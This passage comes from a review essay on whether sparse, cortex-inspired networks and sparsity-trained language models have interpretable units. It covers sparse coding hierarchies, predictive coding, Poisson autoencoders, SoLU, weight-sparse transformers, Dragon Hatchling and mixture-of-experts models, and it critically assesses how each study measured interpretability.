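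Similar methods work on brain scans. In 2022, Khosla and colleagues decomposed responses in the human visual cortex into a small number of nonnegative components. They found components for faces, places, bodies and written words, and an unexpected one for food. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* also finds interpretable dimensions, but each voxel (the smallest volume a scan distinguishes) still mixes several of them. A voxel contains many neurons, so the mixing may come partly from the scanner's resolution, and individual neurons could be more selective.

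These studies suggest that activity in the cortex, like activity in a transformer, has a description that is easier to read than its individual neurons. They are evidence that copying the cortex is not enough to get readable units. A designer would have to add a stronger preference for such units than the cortex seems to have.

### What a sparse objective does to mixing

Taken strictly, the fourth premise is false, because a network that follows exclusive-or rules with ordinary units has to mix variables somewhere. A weaker version, that each mixed unit stands for one combination a person can name, may be enough for readability. A comparison of three codes for the variables a and b shows that a sparse objective can favour such units. In the comparison, each variable is present independently with probability p, and each unit is either on or off.

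| Code | Units | Average number active, p = 0.5 | Average number active, p = 0.1 | Supports exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 1.00 | 0.20 | No |
| a, b, both | 3 | 1.25 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Only a, only b, both | 3 | 0.75 | 0.19 | Yes |

The third code has the least activity and also solves the exclusive-or problem, because the downstream neuron can add "only a" and "only b". It contains no pure units, so with a unit to spare, the penalty favours narrow combinations over pure variables, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. The advantage over the pure code is p², which is 0.25 for common variables but only 0.01 for rare ones. A layer with limited space should therefore use its extra units for combinations that occur often. If a task depends on rare combinations, an objective that only rebuilds the input may not provide the units the task needs.

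The combinations may still be hard to describe, as in the random code for 100 objects. Those in Barak and colleagues' model are hard to describe because the neurons' connections are random. A trained layer is more likely to learn combinations that recur in the data, such as "red square".

Even describable combinations have drawbacks. Suppose a network is trained on red squares and red triangles to respond to red things. If it has only combination units, it must learn the response again for red circles, because the red-circle unit played no part in the training. If it also has a unit for red alone, the response carries over. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* suggests that linear mixed neurons help animals generalise in this way. Combination units also make the network harder to interpret, because anyone who wants to know whether it has detected red must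 check every unit whose combination includes red.

The number of combinations can also become unmanageable. Representing twenty variables with ten values each takes 200 pure units. Covering every pair of values from different variables takes 19,000 more, and covering every triple takes another 1,140,000. The network only needs the combinations its tasks depend on, but a designer rarely knows in advance which those are.

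## Stacking sparse layers into a cortex-like hierarchy

A hierarchy could keep the number of combinations manageable, because each layer would only need units for combinations that recur in the layer below. For example, edge units could feed corner and curve units, which could feed units for eyes and wheels. The fifth premise is that units keep a single meaning as layers are added. Most of the evidence comes from models of V2, the visual area that gets most of its input from V1, and few of these models have more than two learned layers.

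### Why two linear layers make one

Suppose a first layer rebuilds an image x from its activations a, and a second layer rebuilds a from its own activations c. If D₁ and D₂ are the two dictionaries, with one atom per column, then

x ≈ D₁a and a ≈ D₂c, so x ≈ (D₁D₂)c

The product D₁D₂ is itself a dictionary of images. If a second-layer atom combines a horizontal edge with a vertical one, the result is a picture of a corner, which could also be an atom in a single-layer dictionary.

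Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2018), in *From biological vision to unsupervised hierarchical sparse coding*, trained a network of this kind on 400 photographs of faces. Its 8 first-layer atoms looked like edges and its 16 second-layer atoms like parts of faces. But the algorithm infers only the deepest code, using the product of the dictionaries, and the same group later acknowledged that this is equivalent to sparse coding with one layer. Stacking restricts the second dictionary to combinations of first-layer atoms, and a single layer could have any unit that stacking produces.

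Complex cells are an example of what is missing. They respond to an edge at any of several nearby positions, which no single atom can represent. Pooling solves this with a nonlinear step. One common method takes two edge filters with the same orientation, offset by a quarter of a cycle, and calculates the square root of the sum of their squared responses. If an edge gives responses of 3 and 4, the pooled value is 5, and it stays at 5 if the edge moves slightly and the responses change to 5 and 0.

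A model can also learn what to pool. An edge unit's activation can be positive or negative, depending on which side of the edge is lighter. If two units along the same contour are always active together but with independent signs, the product of their activations averages zero. A method that looks for correlations then finds no link between them, even though their absolute values rise and fall together. In *Efficient Visual Coding*, Shan and Cottrell (2013) therefore drop the sign and rescale the values to follow a bell curve before passing them on. The next step in their model groups edges of the same orientation within a small area, much as complex cells do, without any instruction to pool.

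### Corners, curves and textures

In *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) stacked two restricted Boltzmann machines, which are layers of on/off units trained to assign high probability to their data. The probability that a unit is on is a nonlinear function of its input, so the two layers cannot be reduced to one. A penalty kept each unit's average activity near a target of 2% in the first layer and 5% in the second. They trained the first layer on patches of natural photographs, froze it, and trained the second layer on its output. The first layer learned edges, which the second combined into longer contours, corners and junctions.

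Lee and colleagues then tested the model with the pairs of lines that Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu had used to study V2 in macaques. In the sparse model, 17% of second-layer units responded most strongly to angles between 60 and 120 degrees, compared with 22% of the recorded neurons. Without the sparseness penalty, only 2% did. Sparseness therefore mattered for the second layer even when the first layer had learned edges without it.

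The same recordings show why "corner" may be the wrong label. Some V2 neurons responded strongly to any angle that contained either of two lines, and only 29 were highly specific to one angle. A neuron of the first kind looks like a corner detector if a researcher examines only its best stimulus. The model matched the recordings fairly well on several such measures, so some of its corner units probably respond this way too.

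Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, isolated the effect of a sparse objective in the upper layer. They fixed the lower stages by hand. These stages computed 2,592 edge-filter responses per patch, pooled them into 1,296 and compressed the result to 100 numbers. On those numbers they trained 800 units, using either nonnegative sparse coding or a version of independent component analysis (ICA). Some of the sparse units responded to corners, curves, circles and parallel lines. Others responded most strongly to textures that have no simple name. One looked like a detector of horizontal lines with gaps, but it also responded to images of text.

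Bowren and colleagues judged the units by drawing the edges that each one combines and looking at the six patches that activated it most. Looking only at the strongest activations can miss a unit's minor meanings, as it did in the toy models of superposition, so this method cannot establish that a unit has only one meaning.

A heavier sparseness penalty also made the layer less useful for classification but better at filling in missing input. In a test with six possible angles between two lines, a simple classifier using the units' outputs was right 90.8% of the time with ICA, 81.8% with a penalty weight of 0.5 and 47.8% with a weight of 4. The ranking reversed when Bowren and colleagues deleted part of the pooled signal and used the top layer to reconstruct the whole patch. For the larger of two deletions, the mean squared error was 2.67 with ICA and 0.03 with a weight of 4. A strict penalty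 forces a few units to explain the entire patch, so they fill in the gap with whatever usually goes there. Anyone interpreting these units is therefore looking at an estimate of the whole image, including parts missing from the layer's input.

### Predictions from the layer above

In the models so far, signals only travel up. Predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed in 1999 as a model of the visual cortex, adds connections that carry a prediction of the lower layer's activity back down. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of top-down connections in Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, combined this with sparse coding. With all activations nonnegative, the energy for one image is

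E = ½‖x − D₁a‖² + λ₁ Σᵢ aᵢ + ½‖a − D₂c‖² + λ₂ Σⱼ cⱼ

The first two terms are the ordinary sparse coding energy for the first layer. The last two are the same energy for the second layer, whose input is the first layer's activity, a. The second layer can lower ‖a − D₂c‖² by predicting that activity more accurately, and the first layer can lower it by making its activity more predictable.

An example with two first-layer units and one second-layer unit shows a cycle of inference. The first-layer atoms are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent the left and right halves of a contour. The second-layer atom is (0.707, 0.707), which represents the whole contour. Both penalties are 0.1, and all activations start at zero. The image is (1, 0), so only the left half is visible.

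With a step size of one half, each first-layer unit moves to the average of its input from the image and the prediction from above, minus 0.05 for the penalty. Negative results become zero. In the first cycle the prediction is still 0, so the left unit goes to 0.45 and the right unit stays at 0. The contour unit then multiplies each first-layer activation by 0.707, adds the results and subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.218. It sends a prediction of 0.707 × 0.218 = 0.154 to both first-layer units for the next cycle. The table rounds each value to two decimals.

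| Cycle | Left and right units | Contour unit | Prediction sent to each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 and 0 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.53 and 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.55 and 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Settled | 0.58 and 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Without feedback, the first layer would settle at 0.9 and 0, but feedback makes the right unit weakly active even though nothing in the image corresponds to it. The unit's label has to change from "edge here" to "edge here, or expected here", and a researcher can only tell the two cases apart by also looking at the layer above or the input.

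Boutin and colleagues compared this model with an identical stack without feedback, using photographs of objects, two sets of faces and handwritten digits. When they varied the first layer's penalty, feedback cut the second layer's reconstruction error by an average of 42% to 73%, depending on the dataset. The activations also settled in fewer steps. In both versions, second-layer units trained on faces represented curves, eyes, mouths and noses. Without feedback, some looked like copies of particular faces, while those with feedback had longer curves and applied to more images. These descriptions come from looking at pictures of the atoms.

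Adding more layers has been difficult. Sledge and Príncipe (2021), in *Faster Convergence in Deep-Predictive-Coding Networks to Learn Deeper Representations*, report that their group's earlier networks stopped improving beyond two stages because inference was slow and the upper stages never reached a stable code. Each stage of these networks finds a sparse code, pools it, and then finds a second sparse code for the pooled values. A faster inference method let them add more stages. Although training used no labels, units in the later stages developed receptive fields that covered whole objects. Classifiers built on these units performed about as well as networks trained with labels. This is the best sign that a deep sparse hierarchy can represent objects. But a unit whose receptive field looks like a car may also respond to other things, and a classifier can perform well with units that are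 informative only as a group.

### A cost on spikes that nobody added

The designers of every model above chose its penalty. *Poisson Variational Autoencoder* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2024) derives one from the assumption that units communicate in spikes. For each input, a variational autoencoder's encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The objective is the expected reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from a learned baseline shared by all inputs.

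In their version, the code is a list of spike counts drawn from Poisson distributions, the standard model for counts of independent random events. Unit i has a baseline rate rᵢ, and the encoder multiplies it by a factor δᵢ that depends on the input. The KL divergence for the unit is

rᵢ(1 − δᵢ + δᵢ ln δᵢ)

With a baseline of 0.01 spikes, the penalty is 0.01 for staying silent and 3.6 for firing at a rate of one spike. With a baseline of 0.5, those penalties are 0.5 and 0.19. A low baseline therefore minimizes the penalty for units that are silent for most inputs, but it makes the penalty for each burst of activity large.

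This term penalizes departures from the baseline, so it doesn't penalize a unit that always fires at its baseline rate. The reconstruction error does, because a Poisson count varies randomly, with a variance equal to its average, and this noise makes the reconstruction less accurate. With a linear decoder, each unit's noise increases the expected error by its firing rate times the squared length of its atom, which works like the L1 penalty in sparse coding.

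Vafaii and colleagues trained 512 units on 16 × 16 patches of natural photographs, and the learned atoms resembled those of ordinary sparse coding. Only about 2% of units were dead, against about 80% in versions with Gaussian or Laplace distributions. The code was about as sparse as that of the locally competitive algorithm, with a lifetime sparseness of 0.94 against 0.91, but it reconstructed the patches much less accurately. Most of this difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers kept the learned atoms and replaced the one-pass encoder with the competitive algorithm, so the weakness was mainly in the encoder rather than the atoms.

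Vafaii, Galor and Yates (2024), in *Brain-like variational inference*, removed the encoder. Each unit has a membrane potential u and fires at an average rate of exp(u). At every step, the potentials change according to

new u = u + Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦz

where Φ is the dictionary and z is the list of spikes just fired. The second term is the drive from the image. The third is inhibition between units with similar atoms, as in the competitive circuit, except that only actual spikes cause it. After 1,000 steps, 77% of the spike counts were zero and the code explained 83% of the variance in the patches. In overall balance between accuracy and sparseness, the model was statistically indistinguishable from the competitive algorithm.

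Vafaii and Yates (2026), in *Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders*, checked that the penalty on firing comes from the Poisson assumption and not from nonnegative activations alone. Their control was a Gaussian version that replaces negative values with zero. When they raised the weight on the KL divergence from 0.01 to 8, average activity in the Poisson model fell by nearly two orders of magnitude. In the control, it barely changed, and the share of zeros levelled off at about 50%. They argue that the same penalty would apply if any other task replaced reconstruction, which would make it useful in a larger model, but their experiments only cover reconstruction.

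A penalty derived from probability theory does not guarantee units with one meaning, as the earlier example of cats and dogs shows. Suppose each animal appears in 1% of inputs, an active unit fires one spike on average, and baselines settle at the values that minimise the KL divergence. With one unit for "animal" and one for "dog", the KL divergence averages 0.124. With the merged dog unit, which takes over the "animal" part whenever a dog is present, it averages 0.092. The penalty from noise is the same in both cases, so the Poisson objective also favours the merged unit.

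### Readable neurons without a sparseness penalty

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, claim that sparseness is unnecessary. Their method belongs to the forward-forward family, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2022 as a more biologically plausible alternative to backpropagation, the usual way of training networks. Each layer learns on its own, without an error signal from later layers, to be highly active for "positive" inputs and less active for "negative" ones. The inputs are built from image vectors produced by CLIP, a pretrained image model. A positive input is the sum of the vectors for two images from the same broad category, and a negative input is the sum for two images from different categories.

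The network also routes each category to its own group of neurons. The ImageNet photographs fall into about 300 categories, so the model consists of about 300 separate three-layer networks that share no weights. Tang and colleagues describe neurons that respond to more abstract features in deeper layers. One in the first layer responded to eggnog, one in the second to things that fasten or link, such as chains and padlocks, and one in the third to water in the background.

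To measure readability, they collected the 20 images that activated each neuron most. They then selected the neurons whose images were most alike according to CLIP. A language model described what each set of images had in common, and two language models checked the description against captions of the same images. The average score for 430 neurons was 0.83 with one checking model and 0.82 with the other.

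This shows that a network can contain neurons with coherent top images when its objective has no sparseness term. It doesn't show how common such neurons are, because the selection removed the neurons most likely to fail. It also doesn't show that the neurons are selective, because the judges never saw images that activated a neuron weakly or not at all. The lack of a comparison with an untrained copy of the network is a serious gap, because random transformers have scored well on similar tests.

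The study is weak evidence that sparseness is unnecessary. During training, routing sends each image to only about one neuron in 300, so the wiring imposes some of the sparseness that a penalty would. CLIP had also already learned to separate many of the concepts. Networks that Tang and colleagues trained from raw images reached 49.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 65.9% for backpropagation. These networks are the closest to a cortex-like model, but Tang and colleagues report no readability scores for them.

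### Sparse codes in world models

A useful cortex-like model has to do more than encode images. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change after an action, so that a planner can compare possible actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small one with 15 million parameters. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor estimates the next list from the current one and the action. The model never reconstructs the image. If training only rewarded accurate prediction, the encoder could succeed by outputting the same list for every image. Training therefore also pushes the lists towards a Gaussian distribution, which results in a dense code.

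*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) changed the target to a Laplace distribution with its negative half set to zero. At the default setting, half of the target values are exactly zero, and other settings give more zeros. This was expected to help because of an extreme case in which every small region of the possible states has its own unit. An action then moves the activity from one unit to another, which a linear predictor can calculate exactly. This is impractical because dividing each variable into 100 intervals takes 10,000 units for two variables and a trillion for six. A sparse code with several active units is a compromise, as it was for the 100 objects.

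In a simple navigation task, a linear predictor succeeded nearly every time with either type of code. In PushT, where the model has to push a T-shaped block into place, the simplest linear predictor failed with both codes, and large transformer predictors did equally well with both. The sparse code helped two mid-sized predictors, raising the success rate by 24 to 57 percentage points with one and by 36 to 45 with the other. In these cases sparseness improved the model's performance at its main task, which is relevant to the sixth premise.

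The code was also partly readable. In an environment divided into zones with different dynamics, the set of active units identified the current zone as accurately as the full code did, while the sizes of the activations were more informative about position. This result concerns the whole set of units, and Kuang and colleagues do not show that single units have one meaning.

The rest of the objective also affected what the active set represented. In a task where a robot gripper moves a cube, changes in the set at first had a correlation of 0.87 with the gripper's movement and only 0.26 with the cube's. Kuang and colleagues then added a term that encourages the set to stay the same from one moment to the next. The correlations became 0.40 for the gripper and 0.80 for the cube, and planning success did not change. The two codes worked equally well for the task, so neither the task nor sparseness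 determined which one the model learned.

These models are very small compared with the dictionaries of up to 34 million latents that researchers have fitted to language models:

| Model | Learned sparse layers | Units in the highest one | Input | How its units were assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | 200 shown | 14 × 14 patches | Pictures of atoms, comparison with V2 |
| Shan and Cottrell | 2 | 256 | 32 × 32 patches | Drawings of units, comparison with V2 |
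| Bowren and colleagues | 1, above fixed stages | 800 | 32 × 32 patches | Drawings and top six patches |
| Boutin and colleagues (2020) | 2 | 64 or 128 per location | Objects, faces, digits | Pictures of atoms |
| Vafaii and colleagues | 1 | 512 | 16 × 16 patches | Pictures of atoms |
| Kuang and colleagues | 1, at the encoder's output | 384 to 4,096 | Simulated control tasks | Decoding from the active set |

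The stacked models have a hierarchy but mostly encode still pictures. The sparse world model predicts and plans, but its only sparse layer sits on top of an ordinary vision transformer, whose internal units are as hard to interpret as those in any other transformer. None of these models combines several sparse layers with memory, action and prediction over time, as a full model of the cortex would.

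The fifth premise therefore has modest support for a second layer of vision, where most units seem to represent contours, corners or parts of faces, but it is almost untested for higher layers. Nobody has explained every unit in every layer of one of these hierarchies, checked the explanations on inputs that activate each unit weakly, and repeated the test on an untrained copy. The models are small enough that this would take little compute.

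Scaling them up would take more computation, because inference takes many steps. Boutin and colleagues needed 30 to 100 steps per image. At 30 frames per second, that would be 900 to 3,000 updates of every layer for each second of video. Starting each frame from the previous frame's final state should reduce the number. The iterative Poisson model already carries its state forward, but Vafaii and colleagues leave changing scenes and extra layers to future work.

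## Language models trained to be sparse

The largest networks with sparsity built in are language models, so they are the best available test of the sixth premise, that units stay readable in a large model that people would choose to run. They don't match the argument perfectly, because only one of them borrows its design from the brain, and all of them learn to predict the next piece of a text instead of rebuilding an input. They also differ in whether the activations, the weights that connect units, or the routing is sparse. Routing determines which blocks of units run on each piece of text.

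### Ordinary transformers are already sparse

A transformer can have sparse activity without anyone aiming for it. The activation function ReLU sets many units to exactly zero, whereas GELU, a smoother function common in language models, leaves small negative numbers in their place. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a model trained on written records of chess games. For each character of text, an average of about 4,091 of the model's 4,096 units had a nonzero output with GELU, compared with 166 with ReLU. The ReLU figure is 4% of the units, close to the roughly 5% that an average patch activated in SAILnet.

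ReLU units are still often polysemantic. For example, the unit that responded to both Korean text and HTTP requests was a ReLU unit. In the chess study, the units of an ordinary ReLU transformer matched the state of the board slightly less well than those of a GELU transformer.

Sparse activity may still make a transformer easier to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the latents of a sparse autoencoder do, and they used neurons to trace the causes of the model's behaviour. But the few neurons involved in one computation can also be involved in others.

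### SoLU and the features that came back

Researchers at Anthropic tried to discourage sharing by making the units in a layer compete. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GELU with a function they called SoLU:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fraction is the softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Each unit's input is multiplied by its share. In a layer of four units, for example, the inputs (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same length. The first becomes (1.42, 0, 0, 0) and keeps 71% of its length, while the second becomes 0.25 in every position and keeps 25%. SoLU therefore shrinks a feature spread across four units much more than a feature with a unit to itself. Every active unit suppresses all the others, which is a cruder form of competition than in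 the V1 circuit, where units inhibit one another in proportion to how similar their atoms are.

With SoLU alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after SoLU, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With this step, SoLU models of every size, up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

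Some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons looked interpretable in the ordinary versions and about 60% in the sparse ones. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, but they don't know whether this explains the weaker result.

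The normalisation step also allowed features spread across several units to recover their strength. Suppose a layer has eight units, and a feature activates four of them at a strength of 1 and leaves the other four at 0. SoLU reduces each of the four active units to 0.18. Layer normalisation then turns the eight values into four values of 1 and four of −1, the same result as without SoLU. The feature recovers its full strength as long as no single unit is much more active than the others at that moment.

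Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in trained models. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand examples of its activity and found unrelated text much more often among the weak activations after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and unblinded. If the result is representative, anyone who reads the neurons before normalisation will miss features that the model depends on, and may think they have understood all of them.

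The team later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Strong activations can share a theme while weak ones don't, especially in a model whose design rewards clean strong activations. Later results from chess also gave reason for doubt, as Yang and colleagues found that a SoLU model's units matched the board less well than a GELU model's.

### Removing connections

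A different approach leaves many units active but removes most of the connections between them. The cortex is sparse in this sense too, because each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with this kind of sparsity in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). If each unit has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, it is difficult to spread a concept over many units.

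Training limited the number of nonzero weights (the L0 norm). After each training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The limit started at all the weights and fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A milder limit on activations kept the largest quarter at each point in the network. Stricter limits on activations helped at first but eventually gave a worse balance between performance and readability.

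Most of the models had eight layers and learned from Python code. They also had a small dense component, a table of how often one token follows another, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store these frequencies.

#### From a model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues judged readability mainly by the size of circuits, the parts of a network that each perform one task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it, freezing every other node at its average activation. A node is a unit, one channel of an attention module, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. The remaining circuit had to reach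 a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. Gao and colleagues also tried removing the circuit for a task while leaving the rest of the model in place, and performance on that task fell sharply.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

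1. In the first layer, one unit becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second unit becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. Later, an attention head looks back through the text. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a value from the positions that match. Here the first unit supplies the key, so the head finds the opening mark. The second unit supplies the value, so the head copies the type of mark and the model predicts the same type to close the string.

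Both units have simple labels, "opening quotation mark" and "type of quotation mark". But the two units and the two attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 could serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on the full range of training text and found that only some kept exactly one meaning.

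In another task, the model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, so this explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about the complete model is much better evidence than finding a small circuit, because the pruning algorithm had no influence on the complete model.

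#### What it costs

When the total number of weights was fixed, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding units while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave smaller circuits and better predictions. This agrees with the toy models of superposition, where extra units made it easier to give each feature its own unit.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the problem is hardware. Graphics chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for multiplying blocks are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues had not gone beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they think such models are unlikely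 ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They hope to build a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and to learn from it what to look for in larger models.

In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little of this sharing within small groups of nodes may be useful however sparse the weights are, or that the layers may be too narrow. The layers have thousands of units, while sparse autoencoders often have millions of latents.

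### Does the circuit describe the model?

A replication in February 2026 cast doubt on the pruning step. It used models trained on simple stories and tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of the three tasks, with mixed results on the third, and the circuits again looked interpretable. But four checks suggested that they didn't always show how the complete model worked:

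- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task.
- An attention head that focused on the name in the complete model spread its attention evenly in the pruned one, which had found another way to get the answer.
- Some nodes changed their meaning. One was active for male names in the complete model and for female names in the pruned one.
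- Circuits failed on new cases that the complete model could handle. After pruning on sentences about two people of opposite genders, many circuits chose the wrong pronoun almost every time when both people had the same gender. The complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases.

Pruning searches so many combinations of nodes that it can find a circuit the model doesn't use. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, and some of those sets may happen to do the task. Random networks caused a similar problem for automated explanations.

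The replication is evidence against pruning, not against training with sparse weights. It also set removed nodes to zero instead of freezing them at their averages. This gave smaller circuits but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their own circuits failed the strictest tests of faithfulness. These problems do not affect the prediction about long lists, because they confirmed it in the complete model.

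### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) remove a single weight from the unpruned model and record where in the text its predictions change. A language model then writes up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule applies, then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the increase down to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, those places account for 10%. The score is the lower of the first percentage and 100% minus the second, so this rule scores 90%. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least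 75% and applies to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always".

They tested Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70M. The stricter test required a weight to score reliably well across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass on one new sample | Nonzero weights that pass the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
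| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. About 2% of the sparse model's weights are nonzero. If the pass rates hold throughout both models, 15,000 of every million weights in the dense model pass and 985,000 don't. In the sparse model, the same million positions contain 20,000 nonzero weights, of which about 1,900 pass and 18,100 don't. The sparse model has a higher pass rate because it has far fewer unreadable weights, even though it also has fewer readable ones.

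Most weights in the sparse models still failed the test. Some may be readable in ways the test cannot detect, because the rules can refer only to nearby words and not, for example, to whether a phrase names a person. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed. Pass rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

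The study also shows that a readable unit can have parts with narrower meanings. One unit in the Python model responds mostly to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and each got its own rule, such as one for single-digit numbers and another for three-digit numbers. Whether the unit has one meaning or several depends on the level of detail, as in the Albert Einstein example. A unit in the story model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "called" and "shouted". Its weights have five roles, including suppressing the unit for verbs of thought. A researcher can list everything that drives a unit with so few inputs, but this is impractical for a unit with thousands.

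### Dragon Hatchling and its currency synapse

Dragon Hatchling, from the AI company Pathway, is the closest of these models to a cortex-like one. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Dragon Hatchling* as a network of neurons that communicate through local connections. Its activations cannot be negative, and its training includes no penalty to encourage sparseness. In one layer of a small test model, 4% to 7.5% of neurons were active when the model processed a new random word, and about 2.5% were active when the word repeated. The share of active neurons therefore depends partly on how predictable the text is.

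The model remembers what it has read by changing its synapses. If yᵢ is the activity of one neuron and xⱼ that of a neuron in the next layer, the synapse between them changes by

Δσᵢⱼ = yᵢ × xⱼ

This is Hebb's rule again, but it operates while the model reads, and the trained weights stay fixed. If the two neurons' activations are 0.5 and 0.4, the synapse between them grows by their product, 0.2. If either neuron is silent, the synapse doesn't change. The version that runs on graphics chips stores these synapses in compressed form, and the researchers reconstruct a synapse when they want to inspect it.

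Kosowski and colleagues report that BDH models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters rival GPT-2-style transformers on language and translation, though GPT-2 is a modest standard by now. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* (2026) specifies that the model that matched the transformer on translation was an extended version that the company uses internally.

The evidence for readability comes from a model trained on proceedings of the European Parliament. Kosowski and colleagues searched for synapses that could separate sentences containing a concept from sentences without it. They describe one synapse that strengthens at the names of currencies and another that strengthens at the names of countries. The currency synapse responded to both "British Pound" and "livre sterling", so it doesn't depend on a particular word or language.

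They tested only the currency synapse statistically. ChatGPT wrote 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. Pairing each currency sentence with each politics sentence gives 2,500 comparisons, of which 2,368 (95%) favoured the currency sentence. The probability of such a result by chance is below 10⁻¹⁴.

This tiny probability makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test rules out that the synapse is unrelated to currencies, but it cannot show that the synapse responds only to them. The comparison sentences were all about politics, so a synapse for money, trade or economic news could have done just as well. One section of a model with 24 million parameters also has 8,192 neurons and therefore about 67 million possible synapses, so finding two that fit a concept doesn't show what a typical one does.

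A synapse can also have one meaning when both neurons it connects are polysemantic. Suppose one neuron responds to currencies and fish, and the other to currencies and railways. Only currencies activate both, so the synapse between them strengthens only for currencies. Because the model has many more synapses than neurons, it could use the same neurons for many concepts and still have some synapses that appear to have one meaning. Kosowski and colleagues attribute the selectivity of the synapses to sparse neuron activity, but they don't report how many neurons have one meaning.

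In its August 2026 account, Pathway still relies on the same synapse and probability, which it calls proof of interpretability. No independent test of the synapses seems to have appeared. A researcher could choose several hundred synapses at random, label them using one set of texts, and check the labels on another set that includes texts that activate each synapse only weakly.

### Many experts, few at work

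Mixture-of-experts models use less computation to have many units with few of them active. Elhage and colleagues expected these models to have less superposition. For each token, a router chooses a few of a layer's blocks of units, called experts, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of their outputs. Yang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one very wide layer in which every unit outside the chosen experts is zero.

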